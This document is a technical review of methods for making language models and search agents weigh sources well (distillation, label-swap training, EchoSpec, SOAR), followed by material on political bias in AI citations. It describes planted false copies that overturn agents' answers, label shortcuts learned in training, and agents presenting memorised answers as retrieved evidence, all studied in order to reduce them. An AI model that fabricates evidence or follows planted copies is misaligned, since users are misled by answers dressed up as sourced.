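The test was easier than real use because every fake article had a low rating for its source and every genuine one had a high rating. A model could do well by following the ratings, but ratings of real websites contain mistakes. Pan and colleagues left the problem of assigning accurate ratings to later work. They found that their 7B model did better than models that were never given the low-credibility documents, since some of those documents were useful.

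In source-tagged training, each training document carries the name or rating of its source, and the model can learn which sources tend to support correct answers. For example, it can learn to favor careful publishers if they are usually right in the training data. But if a tag happens to go with one answer, the model may learn to rely on the tag and ignore the text.

### Making answers independent of repetition

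Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that a weak source's table could outweigh a government agency's if it was repeated. To correct this, they used distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. Both started as the same small model, Gemma 3 4B. The teacher stayed fixed while training adjusted a small set of parameters added to the student.

Each training example had two versions. The plain version contained two conflicting tables from two sources. The repeated version was identical, except that one of the tables appeared twice. Training reduced this loss (a measure of error):

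loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second term moves the student's answer on the repeated version towards the teacher's answer on the version without the repetition.

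Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 70% on the plain version, but the student gives it 40% when B's table appears twice. Then D is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18, and the second term of the loss is 0.15. If training raises the student's probability to 65%, that term falls below 0.005.

The method needs no correct answers, so training data is easy to make. The researchers used 1,500 examples about 12 invented people, places and products, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The training examples named only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users to check whether what the model learned applied to other kinds of source.

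Training reduced the effect of repetition. In conflicts between a government agency and a table with no source, repeating the unsourced table shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points and the trained model's by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the trained model kept about 72.5% of the original preference. In conflicts between agencies and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. All of these results combine the fine-tuning with a prompt that told the model to assess the sources' credibility.

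The student inherits the teacher's preferences, sensible or not. The experiment also used only exact repeats and forced the model to choose between two answers. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. The method would be most useful against reworded copies, but the training includes no examples of them. It also has no examples of a second report that deserves extra weight because its author gathered the facts independently.

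### Swapping the labels

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested whether models rely too much on reliability labels. They gave models 1,584 claims with evidence. Each piece of evidence carried the name of its website and a reliability label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. The model returned a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a yes or no on whether it needed more evidence.

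The researchers then exchanged the HIGH and LOW labels, left every text and website name unchanged, and ran the model again. They calculated

flip rate = confident pairs with different verdicts / all confident pairs

where a pair is the two runs on one claim, and it counts as confident if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in either run.

A trained 4B model judged a claim that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two of the agency's own figures, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the model's verdict was "supported", with a confidence of 0.95. With LOW labels, the verdict was "not established", with a confidence of 0.3–0.5, and the output included a request for more evidence. On another claim, about a lack of social distancing at a funeral, raising the label of a single Facebook page changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with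 a confidence of 0.95 both times.

Across three sets of claims and two prompts, swapping the labels changed 4–23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models and 16–50% in Veri-R1, a fact-checking model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. In the main test, 13–40% of the changed verdicts were reversals between "supported" and "refuted", and the rest were changes to or from "not established". The models used the labels much more sensibly in their other two outputs, confidence and requests for evidence, which moved in the expected direction in 49 of 50 comparisons.

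Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward covered the format, the verdict and the cited evidence, and had no term for the labels. These are the flip rates in the main test:

| Model | Untrained | After ordinary training | After training with swapped labels |
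|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

Ordinary training raised the 8B model's flip rate in all six combinations of claims and prompt, by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy in the main test hardly changed (67.0% before and 65.1% after), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the 4B model, ordinary training raised the flip rate slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others.

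Among the 311 claims in the training data, every claim with a LOW source was false. A model could therefore get all of those right by answering "refuted" whenever it saw the word LOW, without reading the evidence. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the result at 8B, because the additional flips there were to or from "not established", while reversals became rarer. Developers can easily avoid the problem by counting how often each label occurs with each verdict before training, then adding or removing examples until the label no longer reveals the verdict.

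Su and colleagues propose a remedy, trust-swap augmentation, that does some of this automatically. Every claim appears in training twice, once with its original labels and once with them swapped, and the correct verdict is the same both times. A true claim that had only HIGH sources now also appears with only LOW ones.

At 4B, this reduced the flip rate by a relative 7–35% in four of the six settings. Accuracy held up, and confidence still responded to the labels. The benefit also carried over to a test with all labels removed, a condition the model had never seen in training. However, reversals were as common as before, and 29 claims that had flipped in nearly every earlier run still flipped.

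For the 8B model, the change from 15.0% to 14.7% is too small to distinguish from chance. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned less from the swapped examples because they trained it for the same 25 steps at a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). They haven't tested this explanation.

They also tried rewarding the model directly for matching its confidence and searches to the labels. In a single pilot run, this seemed to reduce label-driven verdict changes, but the effect disappeared across five runs. Each training run of a 4B model cost about $15, so developers can afford to repeat such experiments before relying on the results.

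### What a reliability label may change

In Su and colleagues' test, the text of the evidence must decide the verdict, and labels may affect only the confidence and the decision to search further. In credibility-aware generation, by contrast, Pan and colleagues want the labels to shape the answer. Thomas Germain's page about the hot-dog contest is a good case for comparing the two approaches, because the claim comes from one weak source and nothing contradicts it.

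Under Su and colleagues' rule, the model should call the claim supported, report low confidence and ask for another search. Their first main reason is that the label comes from the pipeline, so it may be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. Their second is that keeping the label out of the verdict loses no information, because the model can express its doubts through its confidence and its request for evidence. The rule would also have protected Data Colada's post about fabricated data, which a system might have labelled LOW because it came from a little-known blog.

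The rule works less well if the search finds no more evidence, as in a data void. The hot-dog claim then stays "supported" indefinitely. Su and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their system recorded requests for more evidence but never carried them out. Many products also state a verdict as a plain sentence with no confidence figure, so the user would read that Germain won.

There is also a probabilistic reason to give the label some influence. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence, and a single source asserts it. The claim is then 90% likely to be true if the source is right 90% of the time, but only 60% likely if the source is right 60% of the time. A product that states claims as fact only when they are more than 80% likely to be true should treat these two cases differently, even if the two pages are identical.

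Reversals are harder to defend. If every source is right more than half the time, lowering all their labels weakens the case for a claim but doesn't create a case against it. About three quarters of the trained 4B model's reversals occurred on claims with at least one HIGH source and no LOW ones, where the swap could only lower trust.

The exception is when sources contradict each other. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's two-observer experiment, a model that had to choose between the observers was right to follow the one with the better record, and to switch when the records swapped. The strict rule would count that switch as an error. This matters little for the main results of Su and colleagues, because only 85 of the 984 claims in their test had both HIGH and LOW sources.

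Su and colleagues accept that other rules are reasonable. They suggest that a system that passes undecided claims to human fact-checkers could let labels cause it to abstain, while a system that publishes its verdicts directly needs the strict rule. The second suggestion is sound only if the system also publishes its confidence, because otherwise it would report the winner of the hot-dog contest as fact.

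A better design would have the model first summarize the evidence at face value, without seeing the labels. The system would then use the labels to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and the product would state the claim as fact only if the estimate passed a fixed threshold. For the hot-dog page, the answer would be that the only source for the claim that Germain won is one personal website. Developers could see exactly how much a label had changed the answer, and correct a bad label without retraining the model.

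### EchoSpec: training an agent to search past copies

The methods so far assume that the model already has the evidence. A search agent may never find it, because copies of a false claim can fill its search results. Yang and colleagues tested five untrained models and seven agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Adding eight reworded copies of a false claim overturned 58–73% of the answers these models had got right. EchoSpec, their training method from November 2026, teaches an agent to keep searching.

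One question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent has to learn that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. Eight planted pages give the wrong year, 1890. The agent Search-R1 searched once, read some of these pages and answered 1890. The agent trained with EchoSpec looked up Flannery, then Hearst, and found the correct year.

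#### The altered collections

EchoSpec trains agents on a collection of Wikipedia passages, which the researchers alter in five ways. For the Hearst question, the alterations would look like this:

| Alteration | What the researchers do | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the evidence | Add reworded copies of the passage about Hearst | 1887 |
| Add a false claim | Add pages that simply assert 1890 | 1887 |
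| Add a true claim | Add the same pages with 1887 instead | 1887 |
| Rewrite the evidence | Change the passage about Hearst to say 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete the evidence | Hide the passages that contain the answer | Abstain |

The pages with true claims and the pages with false claims have the same wording apart from the answer, so an agent can't learn to recognize false pages by their style. It has to check the claim against the passage about Hearst.

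#### Why exact-match rewards destroy abstention

Developers often train search agents with an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The usual training questions make this worse because they all have answers.

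Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to 3–14%. The same reward also teaches agents to stop at the first page that gives an answer, since they rarely lose anything by doing so in an ordinary training collection, where nobody has planted false copies.

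#### The warm-up

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent sometimes produces, and untrained agents rarely searched past the copies. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up. They gave a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, a private note listing the articles that lead to the answer, and recorded its searches. They kept a recording only if it met three conditions:

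- The model reached the right passage and gave the right answer or, if the evidence was missing, abstained after at least three searches.
- It searched for an article named in the note only if the title appeared in the question or in something it had already read.
- It never mentioned the note.

They then deleted the note and fine-tuned the smaller agent on 3,582 of these recordings. The second condition matters most because without it, the agent would have learned from examples in which the model searched for Hearst before it had any reason to.

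#### The reward and the rule for answering

After the warm-up, the agent practices with reinforcement learning and receives these rewards:

- **1** for a correct answer if it has retrieved the primary passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- **0.25** for a correct answer without the primary passage
- **0** for abstaining when an answer is available
- **−λ** for anything else, such as a wrong answer

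The penalty λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose that it has the primary passage and its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its average reward for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only if *p*(1 + λ) − λ is greater than 0. Rearranging gives

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer only if *p* is above | Average reward for answering when *p* is 60% |
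|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With λ = 1, a mistake lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, so the agent should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 3, one mistake cancels three correct answers, so an agent that is 60% sure should abstain.

Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which is lenient. If the agent hasn't found the primary passage, a correct answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold for answering rises to *p* = 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1), or 29%.

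The rule assumes that an answer is available. If the evidence is missing with probability *d*, abstaining earns *d* on average, and the threshold becomes (λ + *d*) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1 and *d* = 20%, the agent should be at least 60% sure before answering.

The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, whether it answers or abstains. The bonus therefore encourages searching without changing the threshold.

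Standard GRPO would make the choice of λ almost irrelevant. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose three of six attempts abstain and three give wrong answers. If λ is 0.1, the reward is 0 for abstaining and −0.1 for a wrong answer, so the average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The final scores are +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and they would be the same if λ were 3. In a trial with λ = 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61–79% of questions it could have answered. EchoSpec leaves out the division, so the scores in this example are ±0.05 for λ = 0.1 and ±1.5 for λ = 3.

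#### Results and remaining failures

| Model and training | Switched to the false answer (eight copies) | Found the primary passage (eight copies) | Correct (eight copies) | Abstained when the evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
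| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0% | 10.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact match | 66.7% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EchoSpec | 30.6% | 26.5% | 17.2% | 52.5% |

The first column covers only questions the model answered correctly before the researchers added the copies. EchoSpec roughly halved the share of these answers that switched, to 29–31% in all three models (the third is Qwen2.5-3B). It also worked with two search tools that the agents hadn't used in training.

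The warm-up and the reinforcement learning both matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 69.4% without the warm-up and 47.2% with the warm-up alone. Using the larger model's recordings for the warm-up mattered too. When the 7B model produced its own, the share was 51.5%. Setting λ to 0 left resistance to copies unchanged, but the agent abstained on only 20.6% of questions with missing evidence. Forcing an agent to search more didn't achieve the same result. Search-R1 still switched 55.5% of the time when the researchers made it search at least three times, partly because it used the extra searches to look up the false answer.

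The trained agents still have serious weaknesses:

- With eight false copies, they answer only about one question in six correctly. The questions are hard for models of this size, and the 7B agent manages only 27% even without copies.
- They are poor at recognizing when evidence is missing. The 7B agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with the evidence deleted, but also on 27.8% with it intact.
- They resist unfamiliar copies less well. The 7B agent switched 19% of the time when the copies came from the model that had written its training examples, and 39% when they came from a different model.
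- They gain less from copies that are true. With eight copies of the correct claim, the 7B agent got about 44% right, compared with 51–63% for Search-R1.

The training also treats the primary passage as correct by definition, even after the researchers have rewritten it. This is reasonable for an exercise in finding evidence, but on the open web the original document can be false, as with the insurance data that Data Colada exposed. An agent trained this way would probably be good at finding such a document, but wouldn't have learned to question it.

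### Separating memory from retrieved text

EchoSpec rewards an agent for retrieving the right passage, but doesn't check that the agent used it. The agent may find a good page, ignore it and answer from memory, then present the answer as if the page supported it. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, which it calls evidence fabrication.

Each time a SOAR agent searches, it gets passages from the search engine and the model's own answer to the same query, which the model writes without seeing its earlier reasoning. The agent then continues with both results, clearly separated, and declares which one its answer relies on. It earns a reward for a correct answer, another for following the format, and a third if the answer matches the source it declared.

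The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the agents' reasoning depended on the information they had. In a 3B model, SOAR reduced the fabrication rate to 4.05%, compared with 16.08% for Search-R1. Showing the two results separately, without the third reward, lowered the rate to 6.75%, so most of the reduction came from the separation. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 37.2% to 41.4%.

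SOAR was also fairly robust to misleading training data. Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. Such training could teach an agent to distrust what it retrieves. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 percentage points, and SOAR's by 0.33.

SOAR distinguishes information in the model's memory from information on the web, but it doesn't help the model choose between two websites. An agent can accurately repeat false claims from a satirical article without fabricating anything. Huang and colleagues haven't tested SOAR against deliberate misinformation. SOAR also rewards answers by exact match, which gives the agent no reason to abstain.

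### Choosing a method

The choice should depend on which failure a developer has seen in tests.

| Failure | Method to try | Size of the models trained | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores accurate labels | Credibility-aware generation | 7B–13B | The source ratings in the news test were always right |
| Repeated text outweighs a better source | Distillation on plain and repeated versions | 4B | Only exact repeats |
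| A label changes the verdict when the text hasn't changed | Training with swapped labels | 4B and 8B | No detectable benefit at 8B, and reversals remain |
| The agent stops at copies, or guesses without evidence | EchoSpec | 3B–8B | Only Wikipedia, with the primary passage always right |
| The agent presents its memory as evidence | SOAR | 3B and 7B | No test with deliberate misinformation |

EchoSpec suits an agent that fails only when it has to search. The first three methods probably won't help such an agent much, but developers should start with them if an agent fails even when given all the evidence. Before training, developers should also decide what a label should be allowed to change, because credibility-aware generation strengthens a label's influence on the answer and training with swapped labels weakens it.

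All of these results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026. EchoSpec worked about equally well at 3B, 7B and 8B, which is encouraging, but that is a narrow range. In experiments by Su and colleagues, ordinary training did more harm at 8B than at 4B, and the remedy no longer had a measurable effect at 8B, so a method that works in a small model may not keep working in larger ones.

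A developer with a much larger model should first check whether the model has the problem. GPT-6 Sol, for example, followed the observers' records perfectly in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If the model needs training, the developer should repeat the training several times and rerun the other source tests afterwards, including some in which the repeated claim is true.

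## Keeping political bias out of credibility judgments

A model that learns to follow source ratings may pick up the raters' politics, and a model that relies on its own impressions of outlets may favor one side without anyone intending it. A credibility judgment is politically biased if a source's leaning changes the verdict when the source's record and the evidence for the claim stay the same. A system can therefore trust a conservative newspaper more than a progressive blog, or the reverse, because of its record of accuracy, but it shouldn't mark either down for its politics. Counting how often a system accepts pages from the left and from the right can't establish whether it is biased, because one side's pages may be more accurate than the other's.

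Checking this across thousands of pages takes statistics, and reasonable measures of fairness can disagree about the same system.

### Four measures of fairness

In this invented example, groups A and B each publish 100 pages. In group A, 80% of the pages are accurate, and in group B, 60% are. A judge accepts 90% of the accurate pages and 10% of the inaccurate ones, whichever group they come from.

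| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pages | 80 | 60 |
| Accurate pages accepted | 72 | 54 |
| Inaccurate pages accepted | 2 | 4 |
| All pages accepted | 74 | 58 |
| Share of accepted pages that are accurate | 97% | 93% |

This judge is fair by one measure, equal error rates. A careful publisher has the same 90% chance of being believed in either group, and a careless one has the same 10% chance. This measure applies the same standard to both sides, but it can be used only if someone can tell which pages are accurate.

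The judge favors group A by 16 percentage points when bias is measured by the difference in acceptance rates. This measure doesn't require anyone to decide which pages are accurate, so biased fact-checkers can't distort it. It also suits questions of value, such as whether taxes should be higher, where readers may want to see both sides and neither is simply accurate. For factual claims, however, equalizing the rates would cause many errors. Even a judge that recognized every accurate page would have to let in 14 inaccurate ones to accept 74 of group B's pages. Cutting group A to 58 instead would mean rejecting at least 22 accurate pages.

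Readers may care more about whether an accepted page is equally reliable whichever group it came from. Here the risk of error is about 3% for group A and 7% for group B. If *p* is the share of a group's pages that are accurate, *t* the share of accurate pages that the judge accepts and *f* the share of inaccurate pages that it accepts, then

accurate share of accepted pages = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

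Even when *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the result rises with *p*. So a judge that sometimes accepts inaccurate pages can't satisfy both this measure and equal error rates unless the groups are equally accurate. Making the judge stricter with group B would even out the risk to readers, but it would also wrongly reject more pages from group B's careful publishers.

The last measure is whether the system judges the same text equally credible under a left-leaning outlet's name and a right-leaning one's. This tests the influence of the name directly and needs no fact-checking. But an outlet's record of accuracy is legitimate evidence, so the result is only informative if the two outlets have similar records.

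Equal error rates are the best main measure for factual claims because they hold both sides to one standard. A gap in acceptance rates is then a reason to investigate. But error rates depend on fact-checkers' labels, which may themselves be biased. Suppose that both groups are really 80% accurate, but fact-checkers wrongly mark 20 of group B's accurate pages as inaccurate. A judge trained on their labels would accept 74 and 58 pages, as before, and its published error rates would look equal. But it would accept 90% of group A's accurate pages and only 70% of group B's (54 + 2 out of 80). The counts would be the same if group B were really 60% accurate, so only outside evidence about the fact-checkers can tell the two cases apart.

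### The leaning of AI citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed conversations that people had with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. Of the 366,087 citations, 9% went to news outlets.

| Models from | News citations to left-leaning outlets | News citations to right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% |
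| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Most of the rest went to outlets in the center. These figures depend heavily on Yang's measure of leaning, which was based on each site's audience. Sites were scored from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did), and Yang counted anything between −0.33 and 0.33 as center. That puts *The New York Times* and CNN in the center, so a measure based on editorial positions would probably show a larger tilt to the left. But the left-leaning group also includes the Spanish newspaper *El País*, which alone accounts for 2.5 of OpenAI's 14.5 points, and the Russian business site RBC, and citing either is weak evidence of a leaning in American politics.

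Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, and the topic had no significant effect on the share of citations to left-leaning outlets. When people chose between pairs of answers, the political leaning of the cited outlets had no significant effect on their choice. A developer who trains on such preferences therefore can't expect users' choices to correct a political tilt in the citations.

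The figures cover only the pages the systems cited, so they don't show how many relevant pages from right-leaning outlets were available. If those outlets had written only 1% of the relevant pages, a 1% share of citations would be no evidence of bias. Ordinary search results are a useful comparison because they draw on much the same web, though they have biases too.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products, Google and Bing. They rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, and all eight services leaned left. The AI products were no more neutral than the traditional ones. Gemini took 6.4% of its rated sources from the far left of the scale. Grok had the lowest share of politically neutral answers, at 16%, though the test was strict, since an answer counted as neutral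 only if its sources averaged exactly zero.

In the search data that Aral and colleagues published in February 2026, Google's AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources than its ordinary results did, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This is compatible with what Zhang, Ye and colleagues found, because AI Overviews can lean less to the left than ordinary search and still lean left overall. The studies also used different queries, with Zhang, Ye and colleagues using mostly searches trending in the United States in summer 2025 and related questions, while Aral and colleagues sampled older collections of real queries and ran them in 243 countries. AI Overviews also cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search, so a more politically even mix of sources isn't necessarily better.

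The tilt can also be to the right. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) evaluated an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming membership talks. They scored each news outlet by subtracting the share of its readers who lean left from the share who lean right. The average score, weighted by how often the service cited each outlet, was +0.17, compared with about zero for the whole population. In 287 answers from web search, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

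The researchers had also run the same questions through the same model and search tool with a nearly identical prompt. In that run, the average was −0.01, and the model cited RÚV 50 times. The two runs took place a few days apart, and the researchers requested citations in a structured list in one and took them from ordinary text in the other. Either difference might explain the change. A measurement of a model's leaning may therefore not apply to a product built on the same model, and anyone who publishes such a measurement should repeat it first.

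### Ratings by models

A system that asks a language model to rate outlets can introduce political bias before it reads any articles. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked language models to rate the credibility of 7,523 sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's web address. They later updated the study with nine models from 2024, all of which showed a liberal bias across the 2,683 sites with a known leaning in American politics. When they told a model that it identified as a Democrat or a Republican, its ratings shifted in favor of that party's outlets. A product that adapts to what it knows of a user's politics could therefore tell two people that different newspapers are reliable.

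*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared the credibility ratings of three open models with those of experts and the public. Democrats, Independents and Republicans had all rated the study's 27 American outlets in surveys. The models' ratings closely followed those of Media Bias/Fact Check and were less consistent with public opinion. Where they matched the public, they came closest to people on the center-left. The 20 German outlets showed no such clear pattern.

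The models' close agreement with experts may simply reflect the presence of the experts' ratings in their training data. When explaining its answers, one model, GPT-OSS 120B, sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a company that labels outlets by political leaning. Because a model may be repeating the rating services' judgments, its ratings are a poor check on whether those services are biased.

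### An outlet's name and an article's content

A system might prefer left-leaning outlets because of what their articles contain or because of who published them. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, separated the two. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from 2024, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, about the same event. A model answered a question that both articles could answer, and cited one or both. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and calculated

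citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones, by margins of 5.0% to 10.6%. GPT-4o's margin was 9.2%, which means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning outlets and 45 to right-leaning ones. Six standard retrieval methods, given the same articles, ranged from 2.8% toward the right to 1.6% toward the left, so in this experiment the tilt arose when the models wrote their answers.

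Removing the outlets' names shrank the preference considerably. Swapping them, so that the left-leaning article carried the right-leaning outlet's name, almost reversed it. GPT-4o correctly identified whether an outlet leaned left or right 99.8% of the time from its name, but only 63.6% of the time from the article's text alone, where guessing would give about 50%.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports a similar experiment in which models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlet, for each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often, and when the researchers switched the outlet names between articles, the models still tended to choose by name. Right-leaning articles were chosen somewhat less often even with the names hidden, so content had some influence too.

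Asking models to be neutral failed in both experiments. In the three-article test, an instruction not to favor any source changed little and sometimes increased the preference for the left and center. Dai and colleagues tried a general instruction to be unbiased and a longer one that told the model to analyze each document's political bias first, but the model's own bias grew in nearly every case.

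These results show that outlets' names affect the models' judgments, but not that the models favor left-wing politics. An outlet's name is associated with a reputation for accuracy as well as a political leaning. If the left-leaning outlets in these collections had better reputations on average, a model that relied only on reputation would have behaved in much the same way. Comparing outlets with equal reliability ratings would have distinguished the two explanations, but neither experiment did this.

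A split of 55 to 45 is far smaller than the gap in Yang's data, where Google's models cited left-leaning outlets about 33 times as often as right-leaning ones. A preference could grow when a model chooses from dozens of pages instead of two, but most of that gap probably has other causes.

### Competing explanations for the tilt

One explanation is that outlets on the two sides differ in accuracy. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that conservatives shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did. A judge with equal error rates for both sides would therefore have rejected more of the links that conservatives shared. But the study measured what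 people shared, not what outlets publish, and a group average can't show whether a particular newspaper is accurate.

Critics of the rating services offer another explanation, that the raters lean left. Politically balanced panels of ordinary people are the best available check on this. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, and weighted Democrats' and Republicans' answers equally. The panel's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan sites and sites that published fabricated news.

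Jennifer Allen and colleagues later found that small balanced groups could also judge single articles. After reading only the headline and opening sentence, the groups agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

This is good evidence that professional raters aren't simply enforcing one party's opinions, but it has limits:

- The 60 sites ranged from famous newspapers to outright fakes. A panel can get a high correlation by telling these apart, without being able to rank two respectable papers of opposite leanings.
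- People distrusted sites they had never heard of, which helped them with obscure fakes. It would also lead them to underrate a careful local newspaper or a specialist blog.
- The fact-checkers of single articles often disagreed among themselves, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard.

The Icelandic evaluation had a similar problem with its raters. Five social science students with knowledge of European affairs flagged sources they considered unfit, including the two outlets with nationalist-leaning audiences. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the students might have held pro-EU views. A national survey offers some independent support for the students' judgments, because the public also rated the heavily flagged outlets as less politically independent, but this doesn't show that the individual articles were wrong.

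A third possible cause is which sites AI systems can access. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that most major legacy outlets block AI companies' crawlers, while state media leave their pages open. This can push a system towards government propaganda, which is a different problem from a tilt between American parties. *Wired* reported in 2024 that nearly 90% of leading news sites in one survey blocked AI crawlers, while prominent right-wing outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart did not. If blocking were the main influence on which American outlets systems cite, they should have cited the right more.

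Agreements between publishers and AI companies may have the opposite effect. The three outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data, Reuters, the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*, are all OpenAI partners, and together they received 42% of those models' news citations. But partnerships can't be the whole explanation either, because News Corp, which owns the right-leaning *New York Post*, also has an agreement with OpenAI, and none of its titles were among the 20 most cited.

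The last explanation is what models absorb in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested a simple version of this, that models favor outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that they don't. Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Later training also matters, since two models built from the same base model had markedly different preferences. Training may also explain the ChatGPT and Claude results in *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025). Of the ten outlets they were given to use, the two models mostly cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. The evidence is thin because both models often cited sources outside the list, which made up 62.5% of Claude's citations.

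The explanations can all be partly true. Yang's study can't separate them, because outsiders see only the final citations. A developer can learn more by recording both the pages a system retrieved and those it cited. If right-leaning outlets make up 1% of both, the model isn't adding to the tilt, and the developer should look at the search index and the supply of pages. If they make up 10% of the retrieved pages but 1% of the citations, the developer should look more closely at the model.

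### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The argument over raters' politics has reached the American courts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into advertising boycotts. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued that advertisers and agencies might be breaking the law if they agreed to avoid certain publishers, and that services such as NewsGuard had helped cut off money to conservative outlets. On this view, agencies that share a rating can end up avoiding the same publishers, as if they had secretly agreed to do so.

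The FTC also attached a condition to the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. The merged company may not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views, although clients can still choose where their advertisements appear. The final version of the condition, from September 2025, also restricts the use of lists that reflect outside judgments of a publisher's journalistic standards.

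NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. It argued that the demand for documents and the merger condition punished it for opinions that the First Amendment protects, and that the FTC was in effect telling companies not to buy its product. NewsGuard also alleged that the FTC had widened the condition at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard rates poorly. NewsGuard says it applies the same criteria to every site, and that some conservative outlets score higher than their liberal competitors.

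A court can decide whether the FTC exceeded its powers without deciding whether the ratings are fair. The useful test of fairness is whether sites of each leaning get similar scores when they have made similar numbers of serious errors and corrected them similarly. The usual arguments on both sides cite conservative sites' scores without making this comparison. A long list of sites with low scores doesn't prove bias, because those sites may have earned them, and bias is still possible even if a few conservative sites score well.

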